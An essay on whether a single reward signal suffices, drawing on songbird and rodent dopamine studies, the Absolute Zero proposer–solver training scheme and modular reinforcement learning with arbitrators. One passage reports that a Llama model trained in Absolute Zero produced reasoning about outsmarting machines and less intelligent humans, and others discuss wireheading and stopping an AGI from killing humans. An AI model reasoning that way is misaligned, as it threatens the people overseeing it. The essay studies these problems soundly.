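One reader of *Reward Is Not Enough* suggested that the songbird's second signal was only a shortcut. A bird with a very large brain and plenty of time might try singing for two minutes and receive a reward of 1 in the first minute and 2 in the second. It could guess that a third minute would bring 3, and the possibility of much larger rewards later would give it a reason to test the guess.

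Suppose foraging always gives a reward of 0.5, while practice gives a reward of q, which starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.01 with each session up to a maximum of 1. If the discount factor is 0.9 per session, practising forever is worth about 2.9 and foraging forever is worth 5, so the bird forages. If the discount factor is 0.99, practising is worth about 75 and foraging 50, so the bird practises. The reader is therefore right that a sufficiently far-sighted agent will practise for a reward of q. But the bird will keep practising even after the song is perfect, because practice then gives a reward of 1 and foraging only 0.5. Making food more rewarding when the bird is hungry would keep it alive, but the bird would still spend all its spare time practising.

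These figures also assume that the bird already knows that practice leads to improvement. A simple learner would have to go through its youth many times before value spread back from the good songs to the early bad ones, but a bird goes through it only once. As the reader suggested, an agent with a good world model might extrapolate from a few practice sessions, so the songbird is a weaker argument about advanced AI than about birds.

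Another reader argued that, with enough time and energy, some reward could induce any pattern of incentives. Byrnes replied with the example of teaching an AGI not to kill all humans, and considered three ways to do it:

- The AGI could learn from experiencing the reward, but by then it would be too late.
- The reward function could respond to thoughts and plans that make the outcome more likely. It would need to understand both the world and the AGI's thoughts, so it would itself be something like an AGI, with its own reward to design.
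- The designers could find the concept "I will kill all humans" inside the AGI's world model and mark it as very bad. This would take better tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings than existed at the time.

The reader then proposed training the AGI in a simulation, where the consequences would be smaller. Byrnes called this intriguing, but said goals learned in a simulation might not carry over to the real world.

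The reader who defended the far-sighted bird also defended Ned's learning rule, arguing that Ned has an incentive to learn eventually that he should change his behaviour and not his interpretation of what he sees. If his brain can't learn to update itself more sensibly, the reader said, the learning algorithm is at fault, not the reward. Byrnes answered that an agent cannot learn from reward that wireheading is bad, because wireheading by definition brings a high reward, so preventing it must depend at least partly on the agent's architecture. They disagree less than it appears, because choosing which parts of the agent the reward can change is a choice about the learning algorithm.

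Byrnes suspects that, in principle, some single reward signal could give an agent any motivation compatible with its current knowledge. But designers may be unable to calculate this signal, especially if it depends on exactly what the agent is thinking. The reader came to agree that a perfect reward might be enough in principle and that a single imperfect one might not. Byrnes's third case, an AGI that makes plans and also talks to people about them, also assumes that the AGI's motivation will be somewhat wrong.

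### Does this refute "reward is enough"?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce abilities such as perception and language. It contrasts this with the view that each ability needs its own problem formulation, based on "other signals or objectives". Byrnes objects that the paper does not clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If reward means reproductive success over many generations, he thinks the claim is trivially true, because evolution has already produced both perception and language. If it means the dopamine-based signal that an animal learns from, he thinks the claim is mostly false, because brains also use predictive learning, additional reward signals and innate circuits.

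Byrnes makes the same distinction for AI. An outer search could use reward to select among whole programs, as evolution selects among animals, or the program could learn from reward as it runs. He expects an AGI to be closer to the second type, but to need other components that reward does not directly train. He is unsure which type Silver and his co-authors had in mind in the paper.

They might reply that an agent with many components is still a reinforcement learning agent, only a more sophisticated one. Byrnes anticipates this reply and says it would be fine, although he didn't get that impression from the paper. On this reading, one reward could define success for the whole agent, which might use predictive learning or several internal rewards to achieve it. Both of the bird's signals would then be compatible with the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would no longer help a designer decide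 which signal to send to which part.

Silver and Sutton have since written that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to let people steer a general-purpose AI reliably. Byrnes quotes the passage in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver and Sutton propose adapting the reward to the user, for example with a neural network that calculates the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. This might bring the reward closer to what the user wants, but it would not determine which parts of the agent should learn from that reward.

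Large language models partly fit Byrnes's expectations. They learn mainly by predicting text, and developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. But reinforcement learning usually adjusts the same weights as text prediction does, so these models lack the protected epistemic part that Demski describes.

### Opposed rewards for two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models with rewards that resemble the songbird's. One model acts as both a proposer, which sets programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. For a typical task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The solver then sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In other tasks, the solver has to find an input that produces a given output or write a program that matches a set of examples. The computer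 checks the answers, so nobody has to supply tasks or solutions.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates the share of correct answers, s. The proposer receives

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

The table shows the rewards for a task that the solver attempts eight times.

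| Correct answers | Solver's average reward | Proposer's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The solver is rewarded for answering correctly, and the proposer is rewarded for finding tasks that the solver often fails. The proposer gets zero for tasks the solver never solves, because otherwise it would do best by setting impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once. As with the bird, adding the two rewards together would destroy most of the information in them. The sum is 1 whenever the solver succeeds at least once, so it would not teach the proposer to prefer harder tasks or the solver to succeed more often.

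Zhao and colleagues write the overall training objective as a weighted sum of the two expected rewards, but during training each response receives only the reward for its own role. A wrong answer in the correct format receives −0.5 instead of 0, and a badly formatted response receives −1. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task. With two roles and three types of task, there are six separate averages.

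The two roles receive different rewards but share one network, so training in one role changes the weights the other uses. The system therefore does not have subsystem-specific reward signals in the strict sense, unlike the songbird design, which gives its two rewards to parts that can learn independently.

After training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 already specialised in code improved its average score on a set of coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6. Zhao and colleagues also saw occasional worrying reasoning in a Llama model they trained in the same way, including a passage about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. They don't establish whether the opposed rewards contributed to this, and they say they have not addressed how to manage such self-improving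 systems safely.

Most of the improvement did not depend on the proposer's reward. Training both roles raised the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the proposer set tasks without any reward, the score still reached 45.4. They suggest that the two roles may interfere because they share a network. They did not try separate networks or a single summed reward for both roles. The experiment therefore shows that opposed rewards can work in practice, but not how much separating the rewards contributed.

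## Do animal brains use one reward signal or many?

If the brain has a global reward signal, the most likely carrier is dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Nearly all the neurons that release it have cell bodies in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, but their fibres reach many distant parts of the brain. These fibres are densest in the striatum, which helps animals learn from reward and choose actions.

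The classic evidence comes from Wolfram Schultz's experiments on monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. Unexpected juice produced a burst of activity in the monkeys' dopamine neurons. After the monkeys learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst followed the light and the juice no longer produced one. If the juice then did not arrive, activity fell below its normal level when the juice was due. The temporal-difference error in the column of squares behaves the same way.

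Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, writes that dopamine neurons "emit a global reward signal" to the striatum and frontal cortex. He also describes neurons elsewhere that send reward signals only to selected groups of cells. Many researchers assumed, often without saying so, that dopamine carried the same teaching signal to the whole striatum. Testing this assumption requires comparing several regions while an animal pursues more than one kind of reward.

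### Song errors and water in the zebra finch

Birdsong suits such a test because it has its own standard of success and its own brain circuit. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can copy it, with no food or water as a reward. The circuit includes Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for singing.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made adult birds hear mistakes in their own songs. A computer detected a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, at random a little under half the time, played 50 milliseconds of song-like sound over it. The dopamine neurons that responded reduced their firing by about 75% after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, they increased their firing by about 77% at the moment the distortion would have come. Recordings of the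 same distorted song had no such effect when the bird was silent, so the neurons were not simply responding to an unpleasant noise.

Only 17 of the 125 neurons the researchers recorded in the ventral tegmental area responded in this way. They traced 14 of the 125 to Area X, and 13 of those responded. Only 4 of the other 111 responded, and some of those 4 may also have projected to Area X without the tracing method detecting it.

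The responses also depended on what the bird could expect. In some birds, the computer distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20%. If an undistorted syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected values are 0.51 and 0.80, and an undistorted syllable should produce errors of 0.49 and 0.20. Firing rose by 67% and 22% after undistorted syllables, roughly the same ratio. It should also have fallen by different amounts after distorted syllables, but it fell by 59% and 63%, a difference too small to be reliable. Gadagkar and colleagues note that dopamine neurons also scale negative errors weakly when animals work for food or juice.

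This experiment could not show which regions lacked the song signal, because most of the neurons had unknown destinations. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) compared dopamine release in Area X with release in a nearby part of the striatum that has no connections to the song circuit. Fluorescent sensors measured the release while adult males sang, responded to a light that signalled water, or courted a female.

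The researchers scored song errors by subtracting the response to distorted syllables from the response to undistorted ones, in units of the signal's normal variation. They counted a score above 2 as a significant error signal. In birds singing alone, all 19 recordings from Area X scored above 2, but only 2 of 9 from the neighbouring area did. The table gives the average responses. The scores for female calls measure the response to the call itself, so they are not directly comparable with the song-error scores.

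| Event | Area X | Neighbouring area |
|---|---|---|
| Light that signals water, male alone and silent | Strong | Strong |
| Song error, male alone | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Song error, male singing to a female | 3.4 | No response |
| Female call while the male is silent | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Female call during the male's song | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The near-absence of a response in the neighbouring area is good evidence that the two regions receive different rewards, rather than making different predictions about the same reward. The distortions were random, so no part of the brain could have predicted them. If the neighbouring area had received the song score as a reward, each distortion should have produced a prediction error there too.

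But the regions don't have entirely separate rewards, because water signals reached both. Area X seems to receive a mixture of song and water signals, while its neighbour receives little or no song signal. It is not obvious why a singing circuit should receive a water signal, but the signal may do little harm if dopamine strengthens only recent activity, since a bird that drinks in silence has no recent singing activity to strengthen.

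### How courtship changes the signals

The presence of a female changed the birds' behaviour and their dopamine responses. Thirsty males collected water after about 78% of the water signals when they were alone and silent, and least often when they were singing to a female. In both regions, the dopamine response to the water signal was also smaller during courtship song than when the birds were alone and silent. In Area X, the average song-error score fell from 7.4 to 3.4. Most of this drop came from the bursts after undistorted syllables, which shrank by 64% on average. The dips after distorted syllables shrank by 27%, with wide variation between recordings.

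During courtship, Area X responded instead to the female's calls, mainly those she made during the male's song. Knocks, distorted sounds and recordings of female calls did not reliably produce this response. Roeser and colleagues conclude that the dopamine system handles competing needs by sending some signals only to the relevant region and by changing what each region responds to as the bird's priorities change.

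A region can change what it responds to without an additional reward signal. A reward function can take the bird's situation as an input, giving a high number for an accurate note when he is alone and for a well-timed reply when he is courting. Area X could receive both numbers through the same dopamine fibres. However, a single global signal cannot explain the difference between Area X and its neighbour.

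### Did evolution find Byrnes's two-signal solution?

Byrnes writes in *Reward Is Not Enough* that evolution discovered "exactly" his two-signal design for the songbird. The evidence for the signal that rewards good notes is strong, but his claim about the other signal, which rewards practice more when the song is bad, goes beyond the evidence.

Byrnes supports the claim by citing his earlier post *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), which discusses a 2011 paper by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg. They proposed a model of how the song circuit learns. One region varies the notes, another tracks the position in the song, and Area X learns which variations work best at each position and biases the notes towards them. The model and the post's other passages on songbirds are about how the bird improves its notes. None of them describes a signal that makes a poor singer spend more time practising.

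Later recordings have strengthened the case for the motor signal. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed 25 syllables in six young male birds from 61 to 100 days old, as their songs approached the adult form. They measured how close each attempt at a syllable was to the bird's adult version, compared with his previous 11 attempts. For all 25 syllables, dopamine in Area X was higher after relatively good attempts than after relatively bad ones. Because the comparison is with recent attempts, the same sound could produce a burst early in development and a dip some weeks later.

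Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to change in the direction that had coincided with high dopamine. This is a correlation, but Kasdin and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers activated the dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch. The birds then raised the pitch of that syllable.

A rise in background dopamine during singing is the best candidate for a signal to practise. Kasdin and colleagues subtracted this rise from their measurements to isolate the effect of song quality. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues also studied young males in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (2025), and Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025) reports that the birds practised at will in individual soundproof rooms. Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* reports that dopamine was above its baseline whenever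 the birds sang, however well they sang, and this might reward singing itself.

This finding differs from Byrnes's design in two respects. First, the rise occurred at every level of song quality, whereas his second signal should be larger for a bad singer than for a good one. The rise resembles the fixed bonus for practising in the earlier example, which gets the bird to start practising but never gets it to stop. Adult zebra finches continue to sing alone after they have learned their song, which fits a fixed bonus at least as well as one that disappears with improvement. Second, the rise was in the song circuit, but Byrnes's second signal should go to whatever part of the brain divides the bird's time between activities.

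Roeser and colleagues saw a similar rise in Area X in adults, but the dopamine neurons that supply it did not show a matching increase in firing, so the rise may have a local cause. The weak response in the neighbouring area does not rule out Byrnes's second signal, because the birds were adults with finished songs, and a test based on single distorted syllables could miss a slow signal that tracks overall quality.

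A better test would be to distort a bird's song for several days and record how long he practises. If Byrnes is right, the bird should practise more, and dopamine in the regions that choose between activities should increase when he decides to sing. Until someone finds such a signal, songbirds provide good evidence for a local motor reward, but only illustrate why an animal might also need an opposing reward.

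### The same error in different regions of the mouse brain

Recordings from mice give more support to the broadcast account. In *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) expected dopamine signals to differ between three parts of the striatum that contribute to different kinds of behaviour. Earlier research had linked the ventral part to innate responses to expected reward, the dorsomedial part to flexible pursuit of a goal, and the dorsolateral part to habits.

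Mice smelled a mixture of two odours and went to a water port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues varied the difficulty of the choice and the amount of water at each port. Dopamine activity in the three regions rose and fell similarly with the mouse's confidence, the odour and the water it received. The researchers could explain nearly all of this pattern with one quantity, the temporal-difference error.

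The main exception was the dorsolateral striatum, where responses to reward were more positive overall and did not fall below baseline when the reward was disappointing. If a mouse fully expects a reward of 1 and the reward stops coming, the error is −1, and a region that receives this error will lower its estimate. A region that receives 0 instead will keep its old estimate, and if that region controls the mouse's behaviour, the mouse will keep making the same choice. Psychologists define a habit as an action that persists after its outcome has lost its value. Two regions could therefore learn quite different behaviour from the same reward, because only one receives the negative errors.

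The mice worked only for water, so the experiment could not show whether food or social contact would have produced different signals in different regions. In Roeser and colleagues' experiment, two regions of the birds' brains also responded similarly to water and differed only with song.

### Separate values for food and water

An animal's needs change, which causes problems for an agent that stores one value for each situation. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) motivates its model with an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then induced a state like severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Standard temporal-difference learning predicts that they would keep avoiding it until they had tasted the salt water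 again and found it rewarding.

In the Reward Bases model, the brain learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type of reward, such as sweetness or salt, and each has its own temporal-difference error. The brain then weights each value by the animal's current need for that reward, mᵢ, and adds the results:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose the juice lever has a sweetness value of 1 and the salt lever has a salt value of 1. A well-fed rat might have a weight of 1 for sweetness and −1 for salt, so the levers are worth 1 and −1. If salt deprivation raises the salt weight to 2, the salt lever is worth 2, and the rat prefers it without any new learning. A rat that had stored only the totals, 1 and −1, could not make this adjustment.

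Planning with a world model could produce the same behaviour. Millidge and colleagues reply that such planning takes a lot of computation and that researchers usually attribute it to the cortex. They point out that fruit flies also adjust their behaviour to their needs, although they have no cortex.

The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some types of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in data from an earlier experiment in which pictures signalled either juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to the banana pictures, some responded most to the juice pictures, and others followed the overall value of the reward. But the data covered 19 neurons from one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. They also show that the model can work if most neurons carry mixtures of the errors, so it does not need a separate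 set of neurons for each reward.

If the weights never change, the separate values add up to exactly the value that an ordinary learner would have acquired from the summed reward. Separating the errors lets the animal change its priorities without new learning, the same benefit that Vamplew and colleagues claimed for separate rewards, but the animal still acts on a single total at any given moment.

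### Dopamine signals that are not rewards

Dopamine also responds to events with no apparent value, so counting dopamine signals is not the same as counting reward signals. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A then B, and C then D, with no food at this stage. Dopamine peaked at every cue. The peaks declined with repetition, and did so faster for B and D, which the preceding cue predicted, than for A and C.

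To check that this was not just a loss of novelty, the researchers reversed the order in another group of rats. As soon as B and D came first, the dopamine responses to them returned, and the responses to A and C, which were now predictable, began to shrink. The dopamine responses therefore depended on whether one neutral event predicted another.

In the main experiment, the researchers later paired B with food. In a final test without food, rats with normal brain function went to the food port more often when A came on than when C did, although neither cue had ever come directly before food. They had learned that A led to B, so they could infer that A might lead to food. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal, and that reward is only one of the things it teaches animals to predict. The recordings show that dopamine followed these errors but don't prove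 that it caused the learning about neutral cues.

Dopamine also affects how vigorously animals move, and a burst of dopamine does not always lead to learning. In *Acetylcholine demixes heterogeneous dopamine signals for learning and moving* (2026), researchers measured dopamine and acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, in the dorsomedial striatum of rats making decisions. When dopamine rose after a dip in acetylcholine, it predicted how the rat would behave on later trials. When it rose before the dip, it had no detectable relationship with learning. When it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted the vigour of the rat's next turning movement. If acetylcholine controls the effect of dopamine in this way, two regions could receive the same dopamine signal and only one might learn from it.

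### Byrnes's account of the brain's training signals

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that is mostly innate. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and with the cerebellum it makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. The innate part is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which calculate the signals that train the rest. He proposes that they send three kinds of dopamine signal:

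- A main reward, based on inputs such as pain, sweetness, hunger and social approval. It trains the regions that make decisions involving trade-offs between different needs, such as whether to go out in the rain.
- Local rewards for particular circuits, such as the song signal in birds. Byrnes suggests that circuits for fine movement might receive a reward for saving energy, but had found no direct evidence for this.
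- Corrections for involuntary responses. If something hits an animal on the head, the brainstem can work out that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier, and can train the flinching circuit accordingly.

Byrnes compares these signals to the marks on a school test. The main reward is like an overall grade, a local reward like a grade for one page, and a correction like being given the right answer to a question. A correction specifies the right output instead of scoring the one the circuit produced, so it is not a reward signal. There may be dozens of corrections, one for each innate response, but Byrnes had found no particularly good evidence that each has its own dopamine signal.

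Byrnes's account can explain why dopamine sometimes increases after bad events. Such increases would be strange if dopamine were a single reward signal, but a correction might need to strengthen freezing or flinching when there is danger. The separate reward he proposes for noticing important things, such as a spider or a hidden lion, would also increase at bad moments. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues cite experiments in which threats activated dopamine fibres in the rear striatum. This is consistent with a separate signal, but doesn't show that the signal rewards attention.

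Byrnes includes social approval in the main reward. On his account, human social drives need many innate rules but not a separate reward signal for each, because the rules' outputs can be added together, as in the delivery robot's summed reward. The rules are hard to work out. Byrnes invites readers to write the part of the reward function that produces jealousy, using only information available to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and without assuming concepts such as "partner" or "rival". The results from courting finches suggest that some social rewards are local, since female calls during song had a much larger effect in Area X than in the neighbouring region.

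In 2023 Byrnes added a warning that the post contained important errors, and he later wrote that nearly all its claims about neuroanatomy were at least partly wrong. He still mostly stands by its arguments for why a brain would benefit from several rewards and from corrections. Byrnes also separates dopamine from the learning by which the cortex predicts sensory events, but Costa and colleagues found dopamine responses to errors in predicting neutral cues. They recorded in the striatum, so their results do not establish what trains the cortex.

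### From different signals to different goals

Two brain regions that receive different teaching signals may still have the same goal. In the mouse striatum, different signals can come from the same reward. In the Reward Bases model, the rewards are separate, but the animal combines their values before it acts, so the part that learns about salt can't make the animal press the salt lever when the combined value favors another action.

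The finches provide the clearest evidence of different rewards, and it is reasonable to think their song circuit steers towards an accurate song. But this circuit controls notes, and these experiments give no evidence that it competes with the rest of the brain over whether to sing or drink. When singing and drinking did compete, dopamine responses to water fell in both regions and the bird drank less. This looks more like one change of priorities across the brain than a conflict between two modules, although the recordings do not show what caused the change.

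To find out whether two modules have different goals, researchers would need to know what each one steers towards when their rewards conflict, or when a familiar action no longer leads to its usual reward. The experiments that raised a bird's pitch come closest to providing this evidence, because researchers changed the signal to one circuit and observed the effect on behaviour. The results show that the song circuit can learn from a signal unrelated to the song the bird memorised, but not whether the bird had acquired a lasting preference for high notes or would give up food or a mate to sing them.

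## How can modules with their own rewards control one agent?

Engineers can set every reward signal in an artificial agent and inspect what each module learns from it, but they have to decide how the modules should share control of one body. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each module learns separately from its own reward function. For each action a available in state s, the module sends an arbitrator an action value Q(s, a), its estimate of the return if the agent takes that action. The arbitrator adds up the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

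Russell and Zimdars argue that adding the modules' values has advantages over designs in which modules only recommend actions. Suppose a delivery module assigns values of 10 to turning left, 0 to turning right and 8 to going straight on, while a charging module assigns them 0, 10 and 8. If each module reported only its best action, the arbitrator would have to choose between left and right. An arbitrator that adds the values gets totals of 10, 10 and 16, so it chooses to go straight on.

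Dividing an agent into modules can also make learning easier. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so there are 25³ = 15,625 possible situations. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each has only 25² = 625 situations to learn about.

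### Attractors

Adding values can go wrong even for the delivery robot with separate charging and delivery modules, where reaching the charger at the top or the drop-off at the bottom ends the episode. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both modules use Q-learning, a common algorithm in which the value of an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

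The maximum is over the next action a′, and "best" means best for module i. The charging module's values are therefore correct only if the robot heads for the charger from then on, and the delivery module's values are correct only if it heads for the drop-off.

| Square | Move | Charging module | Delivery module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up, to the charger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Down | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
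| 2 | Up | 0.9 | 0.73 | 1.63 |
| 2 | Down | 0.73 | 0.9 | 1.63 |
| 3 | Up | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Down, to the drop-off | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On square 1 the robot is next to the charger, but it moves away because the total for moving down counts both a charge and a delivery, even though the episode ends after either one. From square 2 it goes to square 1 or square 3 and then comes back, so it never charges or delivers. A robot trained on the summed reward would go from square 1 to the charger.

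Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such situations attractors. In one of their examples, an agent has a wall on one side and a fruit one step away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own module. If γ is 0.9, moving onto a fruit scores 1 for that fruit and 0.81 for each of the other two, because the agent could step back and then collect either one. The total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and scores 0.9 for each fruit, because each module's value is calculated as if the agent will collect that module's fruit on the next step. The total is 2.7, so the agent walks into the wall. Its situation is then unchanged, so it makes the same choice forever.

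The agent can collect only one fruit at a time. The best plan earns 1 for the first, 0.81 for the second and 0.66 for the third, a total of 2.47. Waiting one step before starting reduces the total to 2.22. Q-learning overestimates the value of moving by 0.15 and the value of waiting by 0.48, so it ranks waiting above moving. It overestimates both because each module takes its maximum separately, and the sum of several maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum. The two are equal if one action is best for every module.

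Laroche and colleagues compare an attractor to Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose between food and water. But an attractor can occur even when one option is better, and choosing at random between the options would not help. If two goals are worth 1 and 0.8, reaching either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9, then going to the better goal scores 1 and waiting scores 0.9 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.62.

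Lowering γ makes the agent more short-sighted, which can stop it from waiting. With three fruits, waiting scores 3γ and moving scores 1 + 2γ², so waiting scores higher when γ is between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.4, moving scores 1.32 and waiting only 1.2. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, in a predictable environment where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four actions, this limit is one third.

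They also prove that attractors cannot arise if, for every module, no action is worse than losing a turn. This condition can hold for a scheduler in which each module is responsible for one task's progress. It fails for most agents that move around, because a step towards one fruit is often a step away from another.

### Valuing the actions the agent actually takes

Russell and Zimdars avoid the error by having the modules learn with an algorithm called Sarsa. Instead of the best next action for the module, Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent takes next:

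Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + η[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Suppose the agent with three fruits starts with the Q-learning values and switches to Sarsa with η = 0.5. It waits once and is about to wait again, so each module's value for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.81 − 0.9) = 0.855. The total for waiting is now 2.565, less than the 2.62 for moving, so the agent moves. If it then learns to collect the fruits in a fixed order, the modules' values for the first move settle at 1, 0.81 and 0.66, which add up to the correct 2.47.

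If the modules use the same γ and η, adding their updates gives the same rule for the sum of their Q-values, with the sum of their rewards in place of rᵢ. The modules therefore jointly learn what one Sarsa learner would have learned from the summed reward, so an agent with separate reward signals can behave exactly like an agent with a single signal. Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa modules produce the best policy for the whole agent, but Q-learning modules do not.

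However, this result depends on how much each module can observe. The agent's next move depends on all the remaining fruits, so a module that ignores the other fruits cannot predict it. Laroche and colleagues study a similar method called empathic planning, in which each module values the action that the arbitrator would choose. They prove that it finds the best policy if every module observes the full state. If the modules observe only part of it, their values are not guaranteed to settle, although they always did in the experiments. The guarantee is therefore missing when modules make learning easier by ignoring part of the state, as the rabbit's modules do by ignoring the food or the wolf.

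Another option is to calculate each module's values as if all later moves were random. These values add up correctly because every module uses the same random policy, so there are no attractors. Modules also don't need to predict the arbitrator. But the values are too pessimistic near danger. Suppose half of the possible moves on a long, narrow bridge lead over the edge. An agent moving at random has only a 3% chance of still being on the bridge after five moves, so these values steer the agent away from a bridge it could cross safely.

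Laroche and colleagues compared these methods in a maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two randomly moving ghosts. A fruit gave a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gave −10. Each possible fruit position had its own module, which observed only the agent's position and whether that fruit was present.

| How the fruit modules calculate future value | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best next action for the module | 0.9 | Went to the centre and moved only when a ghost came close |
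| Best next action for the module | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random next action | 0.9 | Rarely collected all the fruit |
| Arbitrator's next action, as far as the module can predict it | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

A low γ worked well here because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, but it has a drawback when rewards are noisy. If γ is 0.4, a fruit five steps away is worth 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.03, compared with 0.66 if γ is 0.9, so random errors can easily hide it. When Laroche and colleagues added noise to the rewards, the modules that predicted the arbitrator's action did better than the short-sighted ones, even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

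### Accepting a worse target that is easier to learn

Designers may still choose to sum the modules' values, even though the sum is incorrect, if the separate values are much easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. They trained a neural network to reproduce the correct values for 1,000 situations. In theory, the values of the best overall plan lead to better behaviour than the sum of the modules' values, each of which depends only on the distance to one fruit. But with so few examples, the network learned the summed values more accurately and behaved better when it used them. It learned faster still with a separate output for each fruit.

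van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, built larger agents on this principle. They split the environment's reward into components and trained a separate group of outputs, or head, on each one. The arbitrator then added the heads' action values. They accepted that acting on these totals is generally not optimal.

One test used a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit positions, five of which held fruit in each episode. An agent with ten heads clearly outperformed a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent that learns action values with a neural network, although both used the same network. The ten-head agent did best when it calculated the value of each action as if all later moves would be random. When van Seijen and colleagues limited each head's input to the agent's position and a single fruit, the ten-head agent improved, but a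 DQN with the same restricted connections got worse.

In the basic version, all ten heads share a hidden layer, so every component of the reward trains that layer. Only the heads have subsystem-specific signals.

The researchers then tested their agent on Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Each object had its own reward function. Starting from random points in the game, the agent scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier method.

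The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward, because the agent had other advantages. It received the position of every object and learned nearly 1,800 value functions for reaching particular places in the mazes. Giving a standard learner the object positions did not help, and that learner scored only 589. But van Seijen and colleagues did not test a single-reward agent that had both the object positions and these value functions.

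An early version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. The arbitrator multiplied each ghost's value by −1,000 and each pellet's by 10, so a ghost value of 0.01 cancelled out a pellet one step away. The agent avoided ghosts so strongly that it often failed to collect the last few pellets. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined values of the objects that earned points to lie between 0 and 1, and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. This gives the last pellet about as much influence as a whole maze of pellets had earlier. The agent finished more levels, but it no longer acted on a simple sum of the rewards. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) also identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency in agents that combine several value functions to explore safely.

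### Setting the exchange rate between modules

Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to reuse modules written by other people, even if the modules' rewards are on different scales. In their rabbit world, the food module receives 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step, and the wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, an agent that added the modules' values got a lower score. This is expected because the summed reward then gives ten times as much weight to avoiding the wolf.

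Their alternative, Arbi-Q, is an arbitrator that learns from its own reward, which is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. It learns which module to put in charge in each situation, and the rabbit then makes that module's preferred move. The rabbit's score did not fall when a module's rewards were multiplied by 10, because this does not change which move the module ranks first. Arbi-Q also worked equally well with Q-learning and Sarsa modules, because it never adds their values.

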